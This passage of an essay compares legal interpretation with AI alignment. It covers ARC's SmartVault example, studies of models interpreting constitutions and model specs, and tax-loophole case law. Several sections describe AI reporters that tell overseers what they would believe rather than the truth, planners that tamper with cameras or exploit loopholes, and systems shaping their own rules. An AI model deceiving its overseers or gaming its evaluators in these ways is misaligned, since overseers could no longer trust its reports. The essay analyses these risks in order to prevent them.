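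Knowing a subject well does not make a body impartial about its own powers. Roberts thought deference least appropriate when the ambiguity was about how much power an agency had. In *Learning Resources*, the President's advisers may well have known more about trade than the justices did, but the dispute was over whether Congress had given the President a power to tax, and he had a strong interest in the answer. The same concern arises when an AI developer decides what unclear passages in its own rulebook mean.

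## How a superhuman world model raises the same question

The FDA's scientists can teach a judge how chains of amino acids behave before she decides what "protein" means. But an AI system may one day predict events using a world model (an internal representation of how things work) that nobody can explain to the people who rely on it. Those people would still want to ask about the events in ordinary words, and the answers would depend on how those words correspond to the model.

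Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Their main example is an imaginary building that protects a diamond.

### The diamond in the vault

The SmartVault is a building with a camera and many machines for stopping thieves. An AI system operates the machines. Its main component is a predictor, which uses the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video they would rate highly.

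Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe looks good, but so does one that replaces the diamond with a fake or makes the camera show a diamond whatever happens in the room. More cameras might help for a while, but a more capable system could find plans that get around those too.

The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it could not predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report information like this, which its model contains but its ordinary output does not reveal. Christiano and his colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

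### Two reporters with the same score

People can train the reporter on simple plans, where they are confident of the right answers, and hope it also answers correctly about plans they cannot follow. But at least two very different reporters would get every simple example right. A direct translator uses the predictor's model to work out where the diamond is. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

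| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera, then takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations can supply reliable training examples, since a person who saw the third would wrongly answer yes. Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its errors, and neither reporter makes any on these examples. The two reporters are like the doctor and the lawyer on the hospital committee, whose different rules gave the same votes in the first five cases. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

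Christiano and colleagues tested possible remedies on paper by looking for any conceivable situation in which training could still produce the human simulator. One remedy was to favour simpler reporters, because the simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning, while the translator only has to identify how each human concept appears in the predictor's model. But the translator becomes more complicated as that model grows and the simulator doesn't, so the simulator is simpler when the model is large enough.

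Another remedy was to favour reporters that can answer early in the predictor's calculations, before it has computed the final video. Suppose a skilled thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. A reporter that must answer early can answer that the diamond is safe as soon as the tampering is complete, because by then people are certain to believe it is.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general result about such training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world, the system's answers and its rewards as variables linked by cause and effect. They call an answer honest if no other answer is more probable under the system's own model, given what it observes. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken signal can therefore be honest and wrong.

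In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if the engineer is right about every program used in training, she may later miss a subtle bug. A system that predicts her verdicts would then score as well in training as one that reports its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce either. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that a system can learn, then under the paper's assumptions every system that performs as well as possible will predict her verdicts rather than report its own best guess.

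The first of these results is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because a method that cannot guarantee honesty may still produce it. The result also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal calculations as well as its behaviour, including several of the remedies that Christiano and his colleagues considered. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of a system that understands the world much better than people do.

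### A model without diamonds

Ontology mismatch occurs when an AI system's world model is not built from the concepts humans use. In a mild case, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the system's model records what is at each point in space. A translator between the two descriptions can find the diamond's location in the model and check which of the three places contains it.

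The difference could be much larger. A system might represent the room as atoms or fields, with no variable for a diamond. It might forecast a society's behaviour from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs or wishes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose parts match no concept a person would recognise. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, describes learning to map between the system's model and a person's as the core difficulty.

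They compare the task to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. People could run the code, watch the scenes it produced, and perhaps soon see which parts of it corresponded to tables and people. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, but the researchers want to know how to recognise it in any model.

They admit that they can't say precisely what a translation should do, or why one should always exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so a translator could go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human one. This makes sense when the question is whether a diamond was stolen. But if "diamond" has open texture, even a perfect translator would have no answer in some possible situations.

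### Keeping to clear questions

Christiano and colleagues set such situations aside. They count a training method as a failure only if it could produce a reporter that gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a question people already understand. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly robbed the vault. If he instead replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years, it is less clear that he has robbed it, so they would not reject a method for mishandling that case. They call this restricted goal narrow elicitation.

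They restricted the problem to clear questions partly because every method they had examined already failed on those. They also think clear answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. Someone would only have to judge what was going to happen to her over the next day and decide which of her possible future selves she trusted to make the next decision. They expect that a good future will rarely depend on borderline cases, because once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, "something has already gone wrong".

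That is plausible for "alive", but an unclear case is not always a sign of trouble. When doctors first moved an embryo from one woman to another, they made it unclear which woman the word "mother" applied to, yet many families have been glad of the technique. Christiano and his colleagues could reply that people can still make such changes themselves, at a pace they can follow.

The restriction also leaves some kinds of harm undetected. In one of their examples, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips. The viewer could ask many clear questions about his safety without discovering the manipulation. They suggest comparing him with the versions of himself who would have seen other advertisements, almost none of whom would care about paperclips. They present this comparison as their best current guess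 and acknowledge that it may require a system to answer questions about events that never happened.

### Asking why it looks that way

Even narrow elicitation needs a way to handle objects that are hard to classify. The researchers ask why such an object looks the way it does instead of what it really is.

Suppose an AI system represents the world as constantly changing fields, and a woman asks whether she is sitting on the same chair as a minute ago. The system should say yes, although its model may contain no lasting object that corresponds to the chair. In her model, the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05 because it is the same chair. Now suppose that during that minute someone replaced the chair, one tiny piece at a time, with matching pieces. Philosophers have long argued about whether a ship rebuilt this way is the same ship, but it would clearly be false to tell her that the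 chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

The second example is a strawberry that an AI system has assembled from atoms. People may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry, but they can ask why it looks like one. The usual explanation is that someone picked it from a strawberry plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the system did anything unusual. This object has no such history. The reporter may be unable to explain in human terms how the system made it, but it can still report that the usual explanation is false.

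In the third example, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI system's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the reporter should not blame miasma, even though the same people are ill. This resembles Putnam and Kripke's view that "gold" refers to whatever underlies the familiar samples. The researchers consider this case less clear than the other two, because people's idea of miasma is too inaccurate to support many definite statements.

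A question about causes often has a clear answer when a question about classification does not. Asking about causes is also well suited to detecting deception, because a replacement normally looks like the original only if someone has deliberately made it look that way. But this approach works only where people have an explanation in mind. If Bob names Paris as the capital of France because a tiny machine is controlling his neurons, it is false to say that he remembered it from school. But if the machine makes him choose 7 as a random number, the researchers would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people had no better one to begin with.

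Knowing a thing's history does not always settle how to treat it, either. In the litigation over cloned embryos, the Law Lords knew how scientists would make one but still had to decide whether it was an embryo under the Act. A reporter that traced this history correctly would have reported that it was unusual, which they already knew.

### Extending a concept case by case

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a method that could extend a human concept a little at a time without ever making a harmful mistake. The method starts with a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" and an easy set of cases, which people can always recognise and answer correctly. The easy set might be the plans that use only one of the vault's machines. From this set, the method must produce a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no,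 though it may answer no when the truth is yes. The reporter must also answer yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

Since the reporter's yes is always correct, people can add the new case to the easy set and apply the method again. If *E*₀ is the first easy set and *N*₀ contains the new cases, the next easy set combines the two, *E*₁ = *E*₀ ∪ *N*₀. The one after that is *E*₂ = *E*₁ ∪ *N*₁, and so on. Each step adds at least one case and no errors. If the method can always find another case while any remain, the process can stop only when it has covered them all. The reporter would then apply "diamond" and "vault" correctly everywhere, although people had taught it only about simple plans.

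The post argues that this is too good to be true, because people draw on their values when they extend a concept. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event had separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. They could have fitted the pilot into their scheme in several reasonable ways, and they chose according to what they wanted the distinction to achieve. The reporter's training data contains only answers to factual questions, so it is hard to see how the reporter could learn to make such choices as people would.

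The discussion under the post adds the example of a robot surgeon whose plan would turn a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would seem healthy, but the dog's molecules would also be reversed, so it could not live on any food on Earth and would starve. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules might ask only whether the dog would be healthy. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, and so is mirroring the diamond, because that changes nothing people value in a diamond. The argument is that a system has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to know which changes matter.

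Chemistry explains part of the contrast, since a diamond's crystal structure is the same as its mirror image, while a dog's proteins differ from theirs. The training data may also contain more about values than the post assumes. People call a dog healthy partly because of things they care about, such as whether it can eat and run. Many examples of healthy and sick dogs would therefore reveal some of what people want for dogs.

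### Where the argument fails

The post does not claim to prove that such a method is impossible, and its readers found several gaps in the argument. One reader imagined a reporter that identifies essays about astrology and, at each step, learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Each step lets it handle new cases, but it never learns anything about a difficult essay. Adding at least one case at each step is therefore not enough to reach every case.

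The requirement that a yes is never wrong is also unrealistic. If each new answer has a 99 per cent chance of being right when the previous ones were, the chance that 100 answers are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A sensible reporter would become less confident as it moved away from the original examples. Other readers pointed out that repeating the process cannot create information, so if the first examples do not determine whether a mirror-imaged dog is healthy, no number of repetitions will. The post's defenders agree, and say this is why they doubt the method could exist.

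Another reply is that the reporter does not have to classify everything. It could answer yes or no in clear cases, including some that people could not work out for themselves, and "ambiguous" in the rest. The planner, which chooses the system's actions, could then look only for plans in which the diamond is clearly safe, and would never need to determine whether a diamond that someone had taken apart and reassembled was still the same diamond. This fits narrow elicitation well. One reader noted that *Implications of automated ontology identification* initially limited its question to cases with objective answers, and only later required the reporter to handle cases in which the words themselves were unclear.

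But the reporter still has to identify which cases are unclear. The training data would sometimes help. If every pilot in it had both a licence and experience, or neither, a system could detect that the foreign pilot had only one of them and decline to answer. However, almost every case is new in some way, and a reporter would be useless if it called a case ambiguous just because a dog stood where no dog had stood in the training data. The reporter has to treat a new position as unimportant and a mirror image as important, so it needs some knowledge of what people value even to decide when to decline to answer.

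This requirement is easier to meet than the original one, because a reporter can be too cautious without causing a disaster. It could call all mirror images ambiguous, and the owner of the diamond would lose little. Too much caution is still a disadvantage, because developers who take fewer precautions may build more useful systems. The planner also needs at least one acceptable plan whose result is clear. If the dog will die without surgery, and every operation that could save it would change it in a way nobody has considered, a planner that avoids unclear cases will let the dog die.

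## What happens when AI systems are given legal methods

AI developers already write rules for situations they cannot list in advance. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec for its own. Both companies use these documents in training, so an unclear passage can affect how a model behaves.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to imagine running an elevator under these laws during an outbreak of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown asked for the lobby, the model locked them in to keep them safe. After the researchers mentioned that some time had passed,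 it let the couple out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. Asimov's law did not settle whether locking people in an elevator counts as harming them.

### Twelve ways to read a rule

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method, in 2022. A model criticises its own answer using one randomly chosen principle, then revises the answer. Later, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and those judgments serve as rewards in further training. If two models interpret the principle differently, their judgments will train different behaviour.

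He and colleagues measured how often AI models disagree about whether an answer follows a rule. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and asked five openly available models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85 per cent of them.

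They measure disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the readers think an answer complies and the rest think it does not, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of twelve readers dissents, it is about 0.41.

Courts reduce disagreement partly by sharing methods of interpretation, so the researchers tried giving all five models the same method. They wrote twelve methods, one narrow and similar to textualism, one broad and similar to purposivism, and ten based on canons of construction. On the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Judges who share a method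 can also disagree, as they did in *Bostock*.

Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. One model stood in for twelve readers by applying each of the twelve methods in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that reduced disagreement. In one version they also trained the smaller model, rewarding it for wordings that produced agreement and stayed close to the original. They then tested the rewritten rules on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

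| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
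| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first rule probably became easier to apply because it now demands less. A cake recipe does not promote torture, but readers can disagree about whether it discourages and opposes torture. The new wording removes that doubt, but may also remove a duty to object when a user praises slavery. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change in meaning between the versions in the table. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments are not necessarily closer to what the rule's author wanted.

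The sample also consisted of requests that people had already made to chatbots. A wording that ends disagreement about those requests can still leave readers divided over a new one. Similarly, Waismann's chemist could add a clause to the definition of gold and still find a substance that the definition doesn't settle.

### Looking for gaps in a rulebook

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for failures in developers' model specifications by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*). In one, a user wants an exciting story about two fourteen-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Most of the models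 diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

The four companies train their models differently, so this does not show that the rules were unclear. Better evidence comes from five models that OpenAI trained to follow the same Model Spec. Three models from different companies checked each answer from the five against an early 2025 version of that document, and the majority verdict counted. All five answers failed the check for 1.1 per cent of requests in a random sample. The figure was 5.1 per cent for requests where the five models disagreed strongly, and 9.7 per cent in the group with the most disagreement.

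If five models give quite different answers and none complies with the rules, the rules may not allow any answer. Zhang and colleagues found conflicts like this between rules when they read the cases. For example, under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, answering could break the second instruction and refusing could break the first.

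Outright contradictions seem much less common than disagreement, since at least one answer usually passed even on the most divisive requests. In 18 per cent of the cases where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five answers passed. One user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The spec allowed both kinds of answer, much as Hart thought the law allows a judge more than one decision in the penumbra. The researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

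The three models that checked the answers often disagreed too. Any two gave the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the spec rather than carelessness. They suggest that drafters use such disagreements to find passages that need a definition or another example.

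Examples need interpretation as well. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the spec, which included an example in which models should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comments. The example did not settle which of its features mattered, so a lawyer could distinguish the two requests, because a tobacco company's business plan can be accurate, while the essay would have to mislead its readers.

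### Who has the last word

He and his colleagues point out that courts can control disagreement about a law's meaning through appeals, binding precedents and other means that AI training largely lacks. Developers have begun to add instructions on interpretation. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 asks Claude to adopt the reading that makes the document most coherent, judged by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and Anthropic's broader intentions. This resembles Dworkin's method, except that Hercules looks for the best justification of a whole community's decisions, while Claude has to make sense of one company's document.

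The same constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when the people and organisations that Claude answers to disagree about safety. That is easier to defend than letting the model decide, since a model with mistaken values might also misread the rules meant to correct them. But it means the company both writes the rules and has the final say on their meaning, as the French legislature did under the referral law of 1790. A developer may also gain from interpreting the rules in a way that lets it release a product sooner.

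OpenAI's Model Spec of September 2025 ranks instructions by authority, with the company's own fundamental rules at the top. If two of those rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This default produces an answer without settling which principle matters more, much like a legal rule that the person who sues loses when the arguments are equal. The default works only if the model recognises the conflict. Doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when someone urgently needs medical information.

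### Precedents in place of guidelines

Developers could give a model past decisions to follow instead of improving the rules. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first posted in 2023) tested this on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse would rate them.

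For each new comment or post, a program retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was most similar. A person or a language model then marked which were good precedents. The decisions in the marked cases determined the result, even if the person would have decided differently. For comparison, other people and models worked from written guidelines. Thirty-five Reddit users and 60 people from a survey platform took part.

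In four of the five groups, people and language models matched the group's own decisions more often when given precedents than when given guidelines. The improvement was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The difference was not statistically significant in the fifth group, a Reddit community where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents had less to clarify there because the moderators tolerated doubtful posts.

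The precedents helped mainly because they were binding. Participants also made their own final decisions after reading the past cases. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. Participants could apparently recognise a relevant precedent but did not always follow it. In the fifth group, binding precedents had not helped, but participants' own decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on guidelines.

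These are large gains, but the test favoured precedents. The researchers drew the past and new cases at random from the same collection, so most new cases probably closely resembled a past one. "Accurate" also meant matching what the group had decided, whether or not it had decided well, so Alexander's objection to analogy applies here too.

Caputo cites a later paper, a November 2023 workshop paper by K. J. Kevin Feng and others, that takes the idea further by proposing repositories of cases for aligning AI systems. Caputo has since begun working with the University of Washington researchers who wrote both papers.

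Chen and Zhang's system records what people decided but not why, so it has the same weakness as the hospital committee after five votes. Canavotto and Horty's 2022 proposal for a robot childminder includes the reasons. The robot would use the reason model to learn norms from parents' separate rulings. Nobody would have to write a complete set of household rules first, though someone would still have to choose the factors. Jack and Jo could each add rulings as problems arose. The robot could work out from Jo's ruling about Emma's bedtime which reasons she had already ranked, and ask a parent about any she had not. A system that only looks for similar cases has no comparable way to tell that a question is still open.

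### Dworkin, Sunstein and two kinds of training

Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and AI models face the same problem. A judge extends the pattern of earlier cases to a new one, and a model extends the patterns in its training data to a new request. Either way, several extensions may fit the earlier cases or data equally well, so something else has to guide the choice. Caputo therefore thinks people should treat models as decision-makers like judges, not merely as tools for judges.

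Caputo pairs Constitutional AI with Dworkin, because both use principles to guide decisions in particular cases, and he pairs case-based methods with Sunstein. He wants developers to combine rules and cases more carefully, as legal systems do, and thinks that what works in training models could also teach lawyers something about law.

Chen and Zhang's system closely matches Sunstein's account. It needs only the moderators' decision, and moderators who disagree about free speech can still agree to remove a particular comment. The original form of Constitutional AI matches Dworkin's account less closely, because it applied one randomly chosen principle at a time, whereas Dworkin's Hercules has to make his principles fit together. A model trained on isolated principles may never have to work out how they limit one another, and the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAI's spec suggest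 that working this out is much of the difficulty. Anthropic's later instruction to look for the most coherent reading is closer to Dworkin's approach.

### Stricter than human judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran ran two experiments to test how closely models follow legal doctrine. In the first, *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. A military chief had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Half of the judges received a precedent that required this proof, and half received one that did not. The defendant either regretted the war or had mocked the tribunal, which should have made no legal difference.

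The human judges gave the precedent little weight and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran also prompted the model to act more like a human judge, but the 2025 version of *Judge AI* reports that this failed.

*Silicon Formalism*, their follow-up, used a more ordinary case. A passenger sued her friend after a car accident, and the judge had to choose between Kansas law, which capped part of her damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which would have allowed the full $750,000. In some versions the court was in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the precedents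 suggested was the state where both friends lived.

Sixty-one federal judges chose the legally correct state 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Only some older models did worse than the judges, and only slightly. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure from the expected answer as a mistake, because a standard gives judges some discretion. Discretion cannot explain the departures in Wyoming, where the rule allowed none. They also suggest that judges may sometimes depart from the law for good reasons, and that this may be part of how the law develops. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would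 you want law students to be judges?" He suggested that models learn the "official story" of judging from published opinions, which leave out some of the judges' real motives.

A larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), suggests that models can ignore doctrine as rigidly as they follow it. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law, while people balanced the two. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

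A judge who follows the wording of a rule regardless of the result would have fined Fuller's sleeping passenger. These experiments suggest that a model told to apply the law might do the same, although the models Katz and Zamir tested are no longer the most capable. Whether that is a fault depends on whether Schauer or Fuller is right. Someone who worries about powerful systems making their own exceptions may prefer a model that errs toward strictness.

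But strictness does not help when the text is unclear. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could agree on every version of the accident case because the researchers had built a correct answer into each. The models in the studies by He and by Zhang disagreed because the rules often gave no correct answer. A court deciding what a "reasonable" person would have done is usually closer to the second situation. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that a Duke University study of that question found chatbots came close to people's judgments in some areas but showed worrying trends in others.

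### When everyone can check the answer

All these experiments used situations that people can understand and judge. A moderator can read the comment, and a law professor can work out which state's law applies. A system that applies a rule to what is actually happening would therefore score the same as one that predicts what its evaluators will think, just as the two reporters in the SmartVault would on simple plans.

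Agreement among readers can also mislead when they all lack the same piece of knowledge. Suppose twelve readers check the robot surgeon's plan for the dog against a rule that forbids harming animals. If none of them knows about mirror-image molecules, they may all approve it, giving an entropy of zero, even though the plan would cause the dog to starve.

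## Whether the method of the courts would carry over

The twelve readers who approved the robot surgeon's plan might never have learned of their mistake. In a lawsuit, the dog's owner would have had a reason to look for it, because she would have wanted to know why the dog starved, and her lawyer would have hired a chemist to find out.

Courts can extend old words to new things partly because conditions like this one hold, and they might not hold for a reporter on a superhuman world model. Christiano and his colleagues do not discuss courts, and writers on law and AI say little about reporters, so most arguments connecting the two are inferences rather than claims by either group.

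### Who notices the hard case

Judges rarely have to search for hard cases, because people who stand to lose look for whatever makes their case unusual. McBoyle's lawyers, for example, had good reason to argue that an airplane is not a vehicle. A reporter has no opponent to do this, and nobody else can read the predictor's model, so the reporter would have to flag its own hard cases.

The law puts a similar duty on some people who act for others. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey of how developers could use law to guide AI systems, notes that an agent such as an employee must sometimes ask for clarification. But she will know to ask only if she realises her instructions are unclear, and the people who compared finches with whales mostly did not realise how many others disagreed with them.

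Christiano and colleagues suggest training another AI system as a critic to point out ways a person's answer might be wrong. People would use the critic when preparing training examples, dropping any example it made them doubt and keeping only those they were almost certain about. Christiano and colleagues think the critic's task should be fairly easy for a system that can predict both what will happen and what people will conclude.

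Developers could also run a critic against the reporter, like opposing counsel. That would probably save the dog, because a single question about what the dog could eat after the operation would be enough. But a critic and a reporter from the same developer may have the same gaps, unlike the two sides in a lawsuit, who have separate memories and documents. People also have to understand the critic's objections. If the critic's warning is that a plan will disturb something they have no word for, they cannot tell whether it matters.

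### What the judge has to be told

Courts normally establish what happened before they decide what to call it. In *Quintavalle*, everyone agreed on how scientists make a cloned embryo, and the argument was about the statute. Heydari and Leowald observe that much legal practice is determinate once people have settled the facts of a case and their similarity to the facts of earlier cases. If an AI system's model contains no people or objects, a court working from that model cannot establish the facts or compare them with those of earlier cases.

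The best reply is that judges already rely on experts in cases about DNA and collapsed bridges, where they could not do the analysis themselves. They can ask how often a laboratory has correctly identified samples from known sources, and trust it on new samples if its record is good. But such a record cannot distinguish the two reporters in the SmartVault example, because both correctly answer every question that people can check.

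Human experts pose a milder form of the same problem, because an expert paid by one side may learn to say what persuades juries. The other side can call an expert with the same training to explain where the first went wrong. Developers could imitate this by building two predictors separately and comparing their reporters' answers. Different answers would show that something was wrong, but if the answers matched, both reporters might be right or both might be predicting what people would believe.

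Lawyers also cross-examine experts to check whether their answers are consistent, and Christiano and colleagues considered a similar check. People could show a reporter two nearly identical situations, one in which a thief tampers with the camera clumsily and one in which he does it skillfully. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first case is probably predicting what people would notice. The researchers concluded that a reporter might learn to give consistent answers that aren't true, though they thought some version of the check might make honest answers easier to learn than merely consistent ones.

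### A witness or a judge

When California's judges chose the woman who had intended to raise the child, their decision made her its legal mother. But people who ask a reporter whether the diamond is still in the vault want to know what has happened to it, and the reporter's answer cannot change that.

Hart would answer that with some questions there is nothing further to discover. If usage does not settle whether a diamond is the same after a thief has replaced its atoms, someone has to choose an answer. That is a reason to divide the work, as courts do when a jury finds the facts and a judge decides the law. The reporter would act as a witness, describing the replacement and warning that "the same diamond" has no settled use here. People would then decide whether it counts as the same diamond.

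This division works only if the witness can describe events without classifying them. A nurse who cannot say whether a patient is conscious can still say that his eyes are open. Because "open" is clear, her listeners can then consider separately whether he is conscious. Some events in a superhuman model may have no plain description that is both accurate and relevant to what people want to know.

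An AI system could also do the judging and let people check its reasoning. Heydari and Leowald accept that a question with open texture may have no provably correct answer, but they point out that software can still verify an argument's structure by checking that it considers every required factor in the correct order and that each step follows from the last, though somebody still has to supply the factors. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also warns that AI systems could shape the law that governs them, and so in effect write their own rules without any authority to do so.

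Judges also have the advantage of living among the people whose words they interpret. A judge deciding whether toy cars are allowed in a park has probably been to one and already knows that people there want to be safe from traffic. An AI system might know such things just as well, since its training data may include more accounts of parks than any judge could read, but knowing what people want does not ensure that the system acts on it.

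Judges, too, share the community's purposes only in part. The nine justices who heard the 1971 case about mothers of young children were all men, so none had experienced the discrimination at issue. Courts can function despite this because the people they misjudge can protest, vote and sue again. A developer that relies on an AI system's grasp of human purposes would need some similar way for people to contest the system's mistakes.

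### A company that lasted six days

Most disputes that reach court, such as those over who counts as a child's "mother", arise from ordinary life rather than from attempts to test a word's meaning. But an AI planner searches for whatever people will rate highly. If some unclear case counts as keeping the diamond safe, and it is easier to bring about than real safety, a thorough search will tend to find it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes the same danger in statutes, where AI systems might exploit undiscovered weaknesses, or "legal zero-days".

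People have long paid advisers to carry out this kind of search in tax law. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which owned 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the profit. If United Mortgage had sold them and paid her a dividend, the company would have owed tax on the gain and she would have owed tax on the dividend. But shareholders paid no tax on shares received in a "reorganization". The statute defined this to include a transfer of assets from one company to another that the first company's shareholders controlled immediately afterwards.

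On 18 September she had lawyers create the Averill Corporation. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and took the Monitor shares. She sold them at once for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she owed much less tax than she would have on a dividend.

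The Board of Tax Appeals accepted the scheme because every step had really happened and, in its view, such a detailed statute left judges little room to read anything into it. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Helvering v. Gregory*. Judge Learned Hand (1934) accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that the facts might fit the dictionary meaning of every term. But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress wanted businesses to be able to combine or divide without paying tax because the owners still had their money in the venture, but Averill had nothing to do with running any business.

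The tax commissioner had treated the steps as if they had never taken place, but Hand thought this went too far, because Averill had existed and had owned the shares. He ruled instead that its creation was not what the statute meant by a reorganization. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld his ruling in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice George Sutherland wrote that to accept the scheme would be "to exalt artifice above reality".

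The judges knew every relevant fact about Averill, whereas the theft in the SmartVault is hidden. They refused to apply the word "reorganization" because Averill's makers had designed it to fit the definition, while an ordinary reorganization fits because a business is changing its structure. Christiano and his colleagues reason similarly about the artificial strawberry when they ask why it looks as it does.

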